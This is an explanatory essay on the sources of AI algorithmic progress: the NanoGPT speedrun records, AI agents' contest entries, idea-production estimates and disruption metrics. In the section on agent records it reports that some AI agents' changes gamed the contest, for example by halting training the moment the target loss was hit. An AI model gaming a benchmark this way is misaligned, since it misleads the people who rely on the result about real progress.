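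The successful convolutional networks and recurrent models came years after the Transformer, which had shown what large-scale training could achieve and given researchers a target to match. Their success therefore doesn't show that the field would have found one of these designs quickly without the Transformer. Even if another design could eventually have taken its place, the Transformer may have brought progress forward by several years.

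### Gains that small retests can miss

Defenders of failed methods can reply that the retests were too small. The Chinchilla correction would have failed most of these retests, because it gave almost no gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP but a 7.3-fold gain at 10²³. Zhao and colleagues' runs at 1.2 billion parameters used about 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, around 1/300 of the compute in Nvidia's largest optimizer experiments.

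Attention residuals, a current example, let each layer draw selectively on the outputs of earlier layers instead of just adding its input to its output. In Zhao and colleagues' retest, they lowered the average score by 6.1 points at 1.2 billion parameters and 6.7 at 3 billion, one of the worst results. Yet *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes their use throughout the 93 layers of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The simpler explanation is that they need different settings or a different implementation, since Zhao and colleagues tuned nothing for individual methods. They may instead help only in very large models, though the drop in score didn't shrink between the two sizes tested. Moonshot AI's decision to use them is evidence that they work in its system, but not of how much they contribute.

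A method that succeeds at small scale can also fail at a larger one, as HybridNorm did. In the other direction, Merrill and colleagues' fits predict that a purely recurrent model needs more data than a Transformer to reach the same loss at 1 billion parameters, but about 1.7 times less at 70 billion. Small tests can therefore make a method look better or worse than it would be at scale. Missed successes are harder to correct, because an inventor whose method fails at 1 billion parameters will rarely get the money to try it at 70 billion. Repeating Zhao and colleagues' comparison at the frontier would take 20 full training runs.

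## The NanoGPT speedrun as a record of small improvements

Retests usually come long after the original claims, and someone has to fund them. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in May 2024, makes retesting part of the rules. Everyone tries to shorten the same training run and publishes the code, so a new idea has to beat the best combination of earlier ones and can't look better than it is because of a badly tuned baseline.

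In the contest that Jordan (2024) founded and describes in *Modded-NanoGPT*, contestants train a language model on eight Nvidia H100 graphics processors until its loss on held-out web text is 3.28 or less. Andrej Karpathy's copy of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, reached that loss, a perplexity of about 27, after 45 minutes of training. Contestants can change the network, the optimizer and the code, but not the stream of training text. Since the loss varies from run to run, they must submit enough runs to show at the 1% significance level that the average meets the target.

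### From 45 minutes to 86 seconds

METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Over that period, training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Karpathy's run was the first record, so the 76 that followed each made training about 4.6% faster on average (31^(1/76) ≈ 1.046).

Few records were close to that average. Up to January 2025, 18 improvements brought the time down to 3.1 minutes and averaged 16% each. The next 58 averaged about 1.4%. The five largest steps all came in the first six months:

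| Record | Main change | Minutes before and after | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Better learning rate, rotary position encoding | 45 to 31.4 | 1.43-fold |
| 3 | Muon optimizer | 31.4 to 24.9 | 1.26-fold |
| 5 | New activation function, normalized queries and keys, other changes | 22.3 to 15.2 | 1.47-fold |
| 9 | Extra skip connections, other changes | 10.8 to 8.2 | 1.32-fold |
| 12 | FlexAttention | 7.2 to 5.03 | 1.43-fold |

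Together these five gave a fivefold speedup, nearly half of the total on a logarithmic scale. But three of them combined several changes, and FlexAttention was someone else's work. It is a tool in PyTorch, the most widely used software for neural networks, that computes attention efficiently when each token attends to only some of the others. In METR's view, the contestant's contribution was essentially to switch to it soon after its release.

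The later gains were much smaller. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives rough estimates of the time saved by 16 changes made in 2025. Ten changes to the learning method saved about 19 seconds in total, and six engineering changes saved about 9 seconds. No single change saved more than 4 seconds.

### Muon

Muon is the contest's best-known invention. An optimizer's update to a matrix of weights is also a matrix, G. Any such matrix can be written as

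G = U S Vᵀ

where U and V describe a set of independent directions and S gives the strength of the update in each. A few directions usually dominate. Muon replaces G with something close to U Vᵀ, so that the update has about the same strength in every direction.

Working out U and V exactly would take too long. Muon instead scales G so that no strength exceeds 1, calls the result X, and applies this formula five times:

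X_new = 3.4445 X − 4.7750 (X Xᵀ) X + 2.0315 (X Xᵀ)² X

The formula replaces each strength s with 3.4445 s − 4.7750 s³ + 2.0315 s⁵. After five rounds, a strength of 0.1 becomes 0.71 and a strength of 0.01 becomes 0.70, so a tenfold difference almost disappears. The method needs only matrix multiplications, which suit graphics processors, and according to Jordan it adds less than 2% to training time.

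Even this invention had older parts. Jordan had worked out many of the details in an earlier speed contest for small image networks. The idea of using this kind of formula came from a 2024 draft by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse, who were studying Shampoo, a 2018 optimizer. The underlying mathematics dates from 1933.

Two later records improved Muon and spread its calculations across the eight processors. If we credit Muon with all three steps, it made training 1.63 times as fast, which is about a seventh of the 31-fold speedup on a logarithmic scale. Developers have since used Muon in large models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, though the retests in larger models suggest a gain of only 1.1- to 1.4-fold.

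### Depth and origin of the improvements

METR's researcher used an AI coding assistant to rate every record by how non-obvious the idea was. Lowering one constant in the network from 30 to 15 counted as shallow. Bigram Hash Embedding, which gives the model extra information about each pair of neighbouring tokens, counted as deep, and Muon counted as a breakthrough. Of the 31-fold total speedup, shallow and moderate ideas together contributed a factor of about 21, and the deep ideas and Muon contributed a further factor of only about 1.5.

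Methods that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries gave a 6.7-fold speedup, methods they adapted gave 3.0-fold, and methods they invented gave 1.6-fold. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but a third of the later records were inventions. Muon's first version accounts for about half of the inventions' speedup on a logarithmic scale, so the other 19 or so averaged little more than 1% each.

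These ratings are subjective, and even the borrowed ideas were new when someone first proposed them. Still, the ratings support the view that many modest ideas can add up to a large gain. The retests of changes to the Transformer found few that clearly helped, but an experiment on a model with a billion parameters is too expensive to repeat often. Speedrun contestants, by contrast, can repeat a run of two or three minutes until they can distinguish a gain of half a percent from noise.

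### The price of one percent

In July 2026 METR published an estimate of what these gains cost. It interviewed two contributors who together had set 25 of the 82 records up to April. They recalled spending 142 hours on six records with a combined gain of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every record from its code, then raised the estimates by 58% because the model had estimated too few hours for those six records. For the records since number 19, this gave about 16 hours per 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. At that rate, making training twice as fast would cost about $175,000.

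Contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed. One record, a 0.7% improvement, took 25 hours, about 20 of which were mostly failed exploration. For another, a contributor tried about 30 ideas over three days, and the one that worked, paired-head attention, gained 3.1%. Computing power was a minor expense, since each contributor had spent $3,000 to $4,000 on it across all their records. One said the bottleneck was ideas.

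The official history lists only successes, so recollections like these are almost the only evidence of how often ideas fail. They probably understate the time each record took. METR left out about 500 hours that one of the two contributors reported spending over the year on thinking and talking about ideas. That is about 28 hours for each of that person's 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours that the pair reported for the six records.

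Before record 19, a gain of 1% cost only about $200. Contestants were mostly applying published methods, whose inventors had already made the failed attempts. METR estimates that an imported idea takes about 2 hours of work per 1% gain, and a newly invented one about eight times as long.

Once the ideas that were easy to borrow had been used up, the effort needed for a given speedup hardly changed as training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. That is surprising if good ideas run out. Both contributors said that the remaining ideas had become harder to find, but that their tools and intuition had improved enough to compensate. METR doubts that the effort would stay the same over a wider range.

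### The records of October 2026

METR considered the contest suitable for this kind of estimate partly because progress had been regular. From record 19 to April 2026, no contribution improved the time by more than 8%. Two records then cut the time from 67.6 seconds to 6.7, as Brunborg (2026) describes in *N-gram hinted language modeling*.

The first of them, which reached 39.9 seconds, combined at least six changes, including lower numerical precision, a shallower network and a new set of optimizers. Its speedup could still be a combination of modest gains. The sixfold drop from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds came mainly from one idea of Brunborg's and was larger than all the progress since January 2025.

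The machine's ordinary processors had been mostly idle during training. Brunborg used them to build a table from 37 billion tokens of text, listing which tokens follow each short sequence. The model gets the most common next tokens as hints and learns how much weight to give them. The test text includes passages from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice* that appear no more than five times in those 37 billion tokens. On passages like these, a model without hints has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, compared with 0.03 to 0.19 for Brunborg's. But most of the overall gain comes from commonplace text such as birthday wishes and advertisements.

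On a logarithmic scale, this idea accounts for 30% of the contest's total 400-fold speedup. It came after more than a year of gains averaging 1% or 2%, and anyone who had used those gains to predict the largest possible next step would have guessed far too low.

It is unclear whether the idea matters outside the contest. The hints save a small model from having to learn phrases that appear only a few times in its training data. A frontier model trains on trillions of tokens and has already learned many of those phrases, so it may gain much less. The contest also doesn't count the use of the idle processors against an entry. Until someone tests the method in large training runs, it is hard to call it a key idea.

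### Records by AI agents

Four of the records up to March 2026 list an AI system alongside a person. *Aster (2026)* reports gains of 0.9% for Locus, 1.3% for Hiverge and 1.6% for Aster, which made the code use memory more efficiently. The fourth system, Station, found that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. METR rated all four contributions shallow or moderate, but says they look much like recent human ones. Nobody has published how many attempts failed or how much computing power the agents used. A later system from the company Recursive cut the time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds, according to BestHub's *Recursive AI’s First Results*.

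In a July study, METR had six models try to improve on record 78, which stood at 85.56 seconds. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of computing power. After METR reran the solutions to rule out lucky results, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had improved on the record by about 1.5% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by about 1%, while two older models had made no improvement.

METR defined the expenditure horizon as the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same speedup. Agents achieve more than humans on budgets below the horizon and less on budgets above it. The horizon was about $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. These figures depend heavily on the price of human work. If a 1% gain from human work cost $1,000 instead of $2,500, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would fall to $120.

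The contest's maintainer judged about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's good enough to accept. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's faster data loading but described most of the agents' work as fiddling with settings. Some of the rejected changes were tuned so closely to the target that they amounted to gaming the contest, such as stopping training as soon as the loss reached 3.28.

Agents have done better on a separate track, where contestants can change only the optimizer and related settings and try to reach the target loss in the fewest training steps. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents made about 10,000 runs over two weeks that spring. The better one reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. But the agents relied heavily on methods people were posting at the time. When Prime Intellect required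 every idea to be new, they couldn't improve on the baseline.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a larger test in August, with 153 runs of 18 models and no internet access. Starting from a baseline of 3,290 steps, Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 2,726 in just under nine days, closing 82% of the gap between the baseline and the latest human claim of 2,600. Opus 5 reached 2,920 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reached 2,930. These are the best results from several attempts, and two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after a day.

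Most of the models found similar ideas, none of them fundamentally new. The stronger models were better experimenters. They repeated tests with borderline results, removed parts that had stopped helping, and retried ideas that had failed with an earlier recipe. Late in its run, Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that made things worse separately but helped together.

Fable 5's result looks far better than the 1.5% in METR's test, but METR's agents started from code that people had been improving for almost two years, while agents on the optimizer track started from a simple baseline with many known improvements still to make. The two tests suggest that agents can already recombine and tune known ideas well, and this was enough for most of the progress available on the optimizer track. Prime Intellect can't tell whether the lack of new ideas reflects the models' limits or the narrowness of the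 task.

### Gundlach's reading and the limits of a fixed target

Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* compares the contest with the earlier ablations of the Transformer. It takes the 45-minute starting point as a stand-in for GPT-2's methods of 2019, so the 31-fold speedup represents seven years of progress, or about 1.6-fold a year. The ablation study implies almost the same rate, 1.58-fold a year, for training runs of about 10¹⁸ FLOP. Measured over only the 22 months of the contest, the speedup would be more than sixfold a year.

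Gundlach also estimates that almost all of the speedup came from needing fewer operations, and only about 1.1-fold from running them faster. Changes to the architecture contributed most. Two AI assistants estimated the number of operations, so the split is approximate. Gundlach's analysis also predates Brunborg's record.

Because the training text is fixed, better data can't contribute to progress in the speedrun. Gundlach guesses that including better data and better ways of using it would raise the total to about 300-fold since GPT-2, or 2.2-fold a year. The rules also exclude better tokenizers, so a January 2025 run that used one to reach the target in 2.77 minutes didn't count, though the official record was then about 3 minutes.

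None of the improvements that Gundlach examined clearly helps more at larger scale. The speedups on a track for models with 350 million parameters were about the same as for the small model, or if anything slightly smaller. Some improvements, such as learning-rate settings tuned to this particular run, probably work at only one size. Jordan agrees that parts of the recipe are unlikely to scale, but an early test was encouraging. In October 2024, when the small model trained about 3.5 times as fast as at the start, the same methods cut the cost of training a model with 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-2's level by a factor of 2.5.

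The contest could hardly have rewarded an idea that helps only in large training runs. Its target loss is fixed, so each improvement makes the record run smaller and moves it further from the scale of frontier training. Karpathy's baseline used about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and by January 2025 the record run used about 5 × 10¹⁷. The Chinchilla correction, for example, would not have set a record, because it mattered only in much larger runs.

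## Research effort, publications and the cost of new ideas

METR could estimate how much work small speedrun gains took because contributors remembered roughly how long they had worked. Economists try to make similar estimates for whole industries, measuring how much research it takes to improve by one more percent and whether that amount is rising. Many use an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe productivity growth. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) fitted it to a chess program, computer vision and several other kinds of software.

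### The idea production function

For software, the equation is

growth rate of A = θ · S^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is software efficiency, the factor by which better methods have cut the compute needed for a given result. S is the research input, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that depends on the units. The exponent λ sets how much a larger effort speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. If λ is lower, growth rises by less because researchers duplicate work or get in each other's way. The exponent β sets how much harder each further percentage gain becomes as efficiency rises. If β is 0, a team of fixed size can keep up the same percentage growth forever, but if β is positive, its progress slows.

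Suppose A grows at a steady rate. The right-hand side must then stay constant, so S^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β. S^λ grows λ times as fast as S, and A^β grows β times as fast as A. This gives

λ × growth of S = β × growth of A

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of S

Economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, or r. In steady growth, cumulative research grows at the same rate as S, so r is also the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when cumulative research rises by 1%.

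If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, then r = 1.5, so if research input grows by 20% a year, efficiency will eventually grow by 30% a year. When a laboratory suddenly doubles its staff, efficiency grows 2^0.6 ≈ 1.52 times as fast. But each time efficiency doubles, its growth rate falls to 2^(−0.4) ≈ 0.76 of what it was. To keep the growth rate constant through one doubling of efficiency, the laboratory needs 2^(0.4/0.6) ≈ 1.59 times as many researchers. Forecasters care especially about whether r is above 1, because that affects whether AI systems doing the research could keep accelerating their own improvement.

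### Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence that β is positive. It measures research effort as research spending divided by researchers' wages, then compares that effort with the growth it was meant to produce. The density of transistors on computer chips grew by a steady 35% a year for decades, but sustaining that rate took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Crop yields in the United States grew by about 1.5% a year while research on them rose between 6-fold and 24-fold. Across the US economy, research effort has grown 20-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed.

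Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* describes some exceptions. Cotton and wheat yields kept growing for long periods with roughly constant research, and medical research sometimes became more productive before 1990. Among the cases that do count as ideas getting harder to find, the size of the effect varies enormously between fields. Research effort on chips grew by about 7% a year and chip density by 35%, so r is about 5, and doubling the research input eventually multiplied density by about 32. For the US economy, Bloom and colleagues' central estimate of r is about 0.32, so doubling research eventually raises productivity by only about a quarter.

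An "idea" in this work is a unit of percentage growth rather than an invention. Clancy gives the example of cooks who invent one new recipe a year. When they have 10 recipes, the stock grows by 10% a year, and when they have 100, it grows by 1%. By Bloom and colleagues' measure, their productivity has fallen by 90%, although they still invent one recipe a year. Clancy defends the measure by saying that people have come to expect steady percentage growth, and that sustaining it does take more effort. That is a good reason to use the measure for forecasting growth, but it doesn't help with counting inventions.

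Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* reports a more direct attempt to count inventions. Teresa Fort and colleagues (2025) linked US patents to census records of firms and found that the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending had risen by 50% since 1977. The ratio varies so much between firms that the true change could be zero, but it clearly hasn't fallen as Bloom and colleagues' results would suggest. Firms also produced three times as many breakthrough patents per dollar, meaning patents whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. The article concludes that researchers still find good ideas but markets have become worse at rewarding them.

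Patents are an imperfect measure too, because a change in patent law can alter the count without any change in research. The explanation about markets is also weaker for AI. A better seed raises yields only if farmers buy it, whereas researchers can measure how much compute a new training method saves before anyone sells a product.

Erdil and colleagues found a deeper problem in the data for the US economy. Research effort and productivity both rose fairly smoothly from 1948 to 2014, with a correlation of 0.974. This makes it almost impossible to tell λ and β apart, and the 66 yearly observations carry about as much information on that point as three independent ones. They couldn't rule out that λ is zero, which would mean that the measured research effort had no influence on productivity. Few people believe that, but the grounds for rejecting it have to come from outside these data.

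### Estimates for AI and other software

Tamay Besiroglu, one of Erdil's co-authors, had applied the same approach to machine learning in a 2020 master's thesis, which Clancy summarizes. Besiroglu counted the people who published papers on a topic and compared that number with progress on standard tests, including 56 measures for computer vision. The number of computer vision researchers had grown about tenfold, but progress had not sped up, so improvement per researcher had fallen. The results were similar for language processing and for learning on graphs.

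Gains in test scores are hard to compare, so Erdil and colleagues used estimates of efficiency instead. For the chess program Stockfish, they measured research input by the number of tests its developers ran each day. For the other fields in the table, they counted paper authors.

| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% range | Growth of A divided by growth of S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.83 | about 0.6 to 1.1 | 2.4 |
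| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning, from fewer trials | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
| Logic-problem (SAT) solvers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |

The range for chess is based on the published standard error of 0.15. The last column gives the simple estimate, which applies only when growth is steady. For chess, it is almost three times the full estimate because Stockfish's growth was far from steady.

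Chess has 255 observations of efficiency, while each of the other four fields has only one. For computer vision, it is Erdil and Besiroglu's finding that the compute needed halved every nine months. One observation can't determine four unknown parameters, so Erdil and colleagues started from very broad assumptions and calculated how far the observation narrowed them. Under those initial assumptions, r was probably between 0.03 and 37. The resulting ranges are useful if the equation is right, but one observation isn't enough to test it.

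The choice of researchers to count matters just as much. The computer vision estimate counts researchers whose papers the database OpenAlex labels as both computer vision and deep learning. A halving every nine months is growth of about 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale, so a simple estimate of 1.45 for r implies that the number of these researchers grew by 0.64 a year on the same scale, or almost doubled every year. That is believable because deep learning was a tiny field in 2012. But if the relevant group was everyone in computer vision, and it grew by 20% a year, the same progress would give an r of about 5.

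A count of authors also leaves out the computing power they use. If experiments drive progress and researchers have had more compute for them each year, the equation attributes gains to researchers that partly came from compute. Epoch AI describes a related error in measuring output. Standard estimates attribute all software progress to research, but Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that much of it came from scaling up old ideas. If half of the logarithmic gain came from scaling, the r due to research would be half as large.

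Other corrections would raise r. Many estimates for language models rely on Ho and colleagues' figure of a threefold improvement a year. If the true figure were tenfold, as Anson Ho later guessed, the simple ratio would roughly double (ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1). Ho concludes that the returns to research on AI software could be above or below 1. Taken literally, the speedrun's roughly constant effort per 1% gain implies that β was close to zero, but this covers only one small training run over about a year, so it doesn't settle the question.

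Stockfish's history also includes something like a key idea, a small neural network for evaluating positions. The engine's efficiency jumped when developers introduced the network in 2020. To fit the data, Erdil and colleagues needed a statistical model that allows sudden jumps, and even in that model's simulations, jumps this large were uncommon. When they fitted the model without the 2020 jump, the random variation was close to a normal distribution, in which a jump that large is practically impossible. As with Brunborg's speedrun record, the jump's size could not have been predicted from the small gains before it.

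The equation can't separate the number of ideas from their size, and neither can the efficiency trends behind these estimates. A positive β could mean that researchers find fewer ideas than before, or that they find just as many but each one helps less.

### Papers and citations

The preprint server arXiv, which covers physics and mathematics as well as computer science, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. Much of this growth came with the spread of AI writing tools. In October, after its moderators had been seeing more papers with little content, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. The number of submissions is therefore a better measure of how easy papers are to write than of how many ideas they contain.

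More papers could slow the spread of new ideas. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In fields that publish many papers a year, the most-cited works tend to stay the same, and scholars struggle to get published, read and cited unless they refer to those works. New papers in these fields rarely become highly cited, and those that do don't build up attention gradually. Chu and Evans suggest that large fields may be unable to move beyond their existing canon.

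Their explanation is plausible, since nobody can read everything in a field that publishes thousands of papers a month, and established works are the easiest to recognize. But the pattern could instead come from how fields develop over time. A young field might try many approaches, settle on the most productive one and then grow because of it. Chu and Evans acknowledge in their supplement that their analysis can't rule this out. This second explanation fits deep learning quite well. The Transformer became the standard design, the field grew around it, and later retests found few changes that clearly improved it. Its place in the canon may reflect researchers' narrow habits, their good judgment or both, and citation counts would look the same in each case.

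There is less evidence specific to AI. The forum post *Are new ideas in AI getting harder to find?* finds that the field's "burden of knowledge" is rising, meaning that researchers have to master more earlier work before they can add to it. It takes larger research teams and longer reference lists as signs of this. But teams may also have grown because experiments now need engineers to run them, and reference lists may have grown because there are more papers to cite. Neither trend shows that AI researchers are exploring a narrower range of ideas.

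A fiercer debate concerns how disruptive new work is. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become much less likely to break with the past. They used the CD index, which depends on what later authors cite. Let F be the number of later papers that cite a given paper but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite only its references. Then

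CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

If 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite both it and its references, and 20 cite only its references, the index is (60 − 20)/100 = 0.4. A value of 1 means the paper completely replaced what came before it, and −1 means every later paper cites it together with its predecessors. By this measure, a later paper that cites Bahdanau and colleagues alongside the Transformer makes the Transformer look less disruptive.

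*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) points out that if a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are zero, so a single later citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. A bug in the plotting software had hidden 972,161 papers with this score from the charts in the 2023 study, though they were still included in the averages. In a second database, 97% of the papers with a score of 1 had no recorded references. Holst and colleagues checked 100 of these papers, and 93 had references that the database had missed. Such gaps are more common in older records, so the average score falls as record-keeping improves.

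When they removed the papers and patents with a score of 1, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents, including those in computing and communications. They also shuffled the citations at random while keeping each paper's number of references. The decline was nearly the same in the shuffled data, even though the links between papers were now meaningless.

*Nature* published their criticism in August 2026 under a milder title, saying that such artefacts "can partially drive" the decline. Vincent Ginis, who led the work at VUB, a university in Brussels, says that correcting the errors removes almost the entire decline but doesn't show that science is becoming more groundbreaking. Park and colleagues replied in the same issue. According to INSEAD, the business school where Park works, they applied the critics' own data, exclusions and statistical model and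 still found a decline as large as the gap between an average paper and one by a Nobel laureate. They also found that a fifth of the works in the critics' dataset were editorials, obituaries, book reviews and children's books rather than research, and really do have no references.

In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, an earlier version of their reply, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) cite nearly 100 other studies that found a decline, some of which used the text of papers or the displacement of firms instead of citations. The studies that don't use citations are the strongest part of their case, because missing references can't affect them. However, *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) describes work by Macher and colleagues, who restored patent citations missing from the original data and found that disruption was rising in several areas of information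 technology. Longer reference lists also push the index down, even if papers are just as original, because the more works a paper cites, the more later papers will happen to cite one of them, which raises B and R.

The average probably still declines after the corrections, but that would be weak evidence about how often fundamental ideas appear. Park and colleagues say that breakthroughs still happen but make up a shrinking share of a rapidly growing literature. If the number of papers doubled while the number of breakthroughs stayed the same, the share would halve. Even if the number of breakthroughs rose by 50% over the same period, the share would fall by a quarter.

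### The compute behind published innovations

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining innovations in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Starting from models that developers had built let him avoid most of the literature that nobody uses. For each innovation, he added up the compute for all the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it.

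The amounts of computation are small. All the experiments in the original Transformer paper together took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. One Nvidia H100, a chip released five years later, could do that many operations in about 11 hours at its full theoretical speed. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no computation, because they were faster ways of getting the same mathematical result. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. Testing ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's memory over many processors, required hundreds of processors but no complete training run.

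Barnett asked whether governments could slow progress in AI methods by limiting access to compute. Limiting researchers to eight H100s, or to the compute used to train GPT-2, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations in the study. That figure overstates the effect of a limit, since researchers would have found ways to use less compute or run their machines for longer.

Among innovations that needed significant compute to develop, though, the amount used grew 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). The compute a dollar buys grew only 1.3-fold a year, so spending on this compute must have risen about 1.9-fold a year. If compute use kept growing at the same rate until 2028, a typical new innovation would then take 10²⁴ FLOP to develop, 25,000 times as much as the Transformer did.

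This doesn't establish that ideas are getting more expensive, because Barnett measured the computing power researchers used, which may be more than they needed. People with larger machines run larger experiments, and reviewers and colleagues expect tests on increasingly large models. On the other hand, his figures leave out failed experiments and most later testing at scale, both of which can cost far more than the published runs. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. A laboratory therefore has to pay for large-scale tests before it knows which ideas to keep.

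Of the measures here, Barnett's catalogue comes closest to a count of ideas, but it counts every entry equally, whatever its effect. The experiments behind RMSNorm, a simpler formula for normalization, took 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, more than three times as much as those behind the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues found in ablations that RMSNorm cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.09, and they estimated a factor in the hundreds for the Transformer at the scale of 2023. Barnett suggests measuring the gain from each innovation as well as the compute used to develop it, which would show whether ideas that took more compute tend to be better. These two entries suggest that the relationship is weak.

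The list also depends on what developers chose to cite. Five of the 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek itself, and companies are more likely to mention their own work. The list omits post-training, including reasoning training. Because both models are open, it also can't include methods that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind developed and never published.

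## Laboratory records and tests of AI-generated ideas

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind keep many of their methods secret, so a list of ideas from published papers leaves out part of what makes the leading models better. But people at these companies have described how often they find improvements, how fast their models' loss is falling and how much of the research AI now does. Outsiders can check very little of this, and most of it is about overall progress rather than particular ideas.

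### Amodei's compute multipliers

In a 2025 essay that Byrnes quotes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Dario Amodei describes improvements as "compute multipliers". A multiplier of 2 gives the same result for half the money. This is close to the compute-equivalent gain, except that Amodei also includes better ways of running a model on the same hardware. He writes that every leading AI company regularly finds many multipliers, frequently of about 1.2, sometimes of about 2, and once in a while of about 10. He guesses that together they now raise efficiency about fourfold a year, up from his team's 2020 estimate of 1.68-fold a year.

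On a logarithmic scale, one tenfold multiplier equals about 13 of the small ones. If tenfold ideas arrived every three years, as Morris's list implies, they would account for about 55% of fourfold annual progress, and three or four small multipliers a year would account for the rest. If they arrived once a decade, their share would be 17%. Amodei's account therefore supports the claim that big ideas are rare, but it doesn't show whether they produce most of the progress, because he never says how long "once in a while" is.

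A fourfold gain each year for seven years comes to about 16,000-fold, a total Byrnes doubts. Byrnes thinks Amodei must believe in a gain of at least 3,000-fold since the first large Transformers. But apart from the Chinchilla correction, Byrnes can find less than a tenfold gain from the core learning algorithm over that time. Byrnes favours double counting as the explanation, with a company crediting its own methods with savings that outsiders have already counted as more or better hardware. Gains from hardware-specific work are also limited, because no chip can exceed its theoretical maximum speed.

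Amodei's wording gives this objection some support. He notes that the 2020 figure left out hardware and efficiency, then gives a higher figure that may include both. If it does, removing the effect of cheaper computation, which Epoch AI estimates at 30% a year, leaves about threefold a year.

Some of Byrnes's readers suggested that Amodei meant only the current rate, but Byrnes considers that reading too generous. If the rate had climbed steadily from 1.68 in 2018 to 4 in 2025, the total gain would be about 800-fold. Byrnes's own guesses can produce a similar total. Tenfold for learning methods, 8-fold for data and 2.5-fold for hardware-specific work, multiplied by Gundlach and colleagues' 3.7-fold for the Chinchilla correction, give 740-fold. The match is partly luck, because real gains overlap and the figure for data was a guess about one small model. Still, Byrnes and Amodei may disagree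 more about how much of the efficiency gain to call algorithmic than about its size.

Byrnes admits he has no experience training language models. If Anthropic has found a tenfold multiplier and kept it secret, nobody outside the company could include it in a calculation like this.

### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki published the pretraining losses of 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its code excluded from training data. Microsoft then tested its MAI-2 model on the same sample with the same tokenizer. The table converts some of these losses into the average (geometric mean) probability that a model assigned to the correct next token, e^(−loss).

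| Model | Loss | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began solving major mathematical problems | about 0.76 | 47% |

For almost three years the loss hardly moved. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, points out that GPT-5.2, from late 2025, did little better than GPT-4, and that OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. GPT-4.5 was an exception because it was larger. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the data and found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. A drop from 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate.

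The flat period is strong evidence that progress doesn't always depend on better pretraining. IT之家 reports more of the figures Kaplan published in reply to Pachocki. OpenAI's o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, but o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index and o3 scored 149. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet also had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. The larger rise came with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first Claude that could reason at length before answering. Reasoning training probably explains much of this progress, although post-training also improved in other ways.

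The steep fall since February is harder to attribute. More compute, better data and better methods all lower the loss, and OpenAI hasn't published how much of each went into its models. In a footnote, OpenAI mostly credits long-term research and investments in compute. The research part could come from a single key idea or from dozens of small multipliers that the company happened to combine in the same few models.

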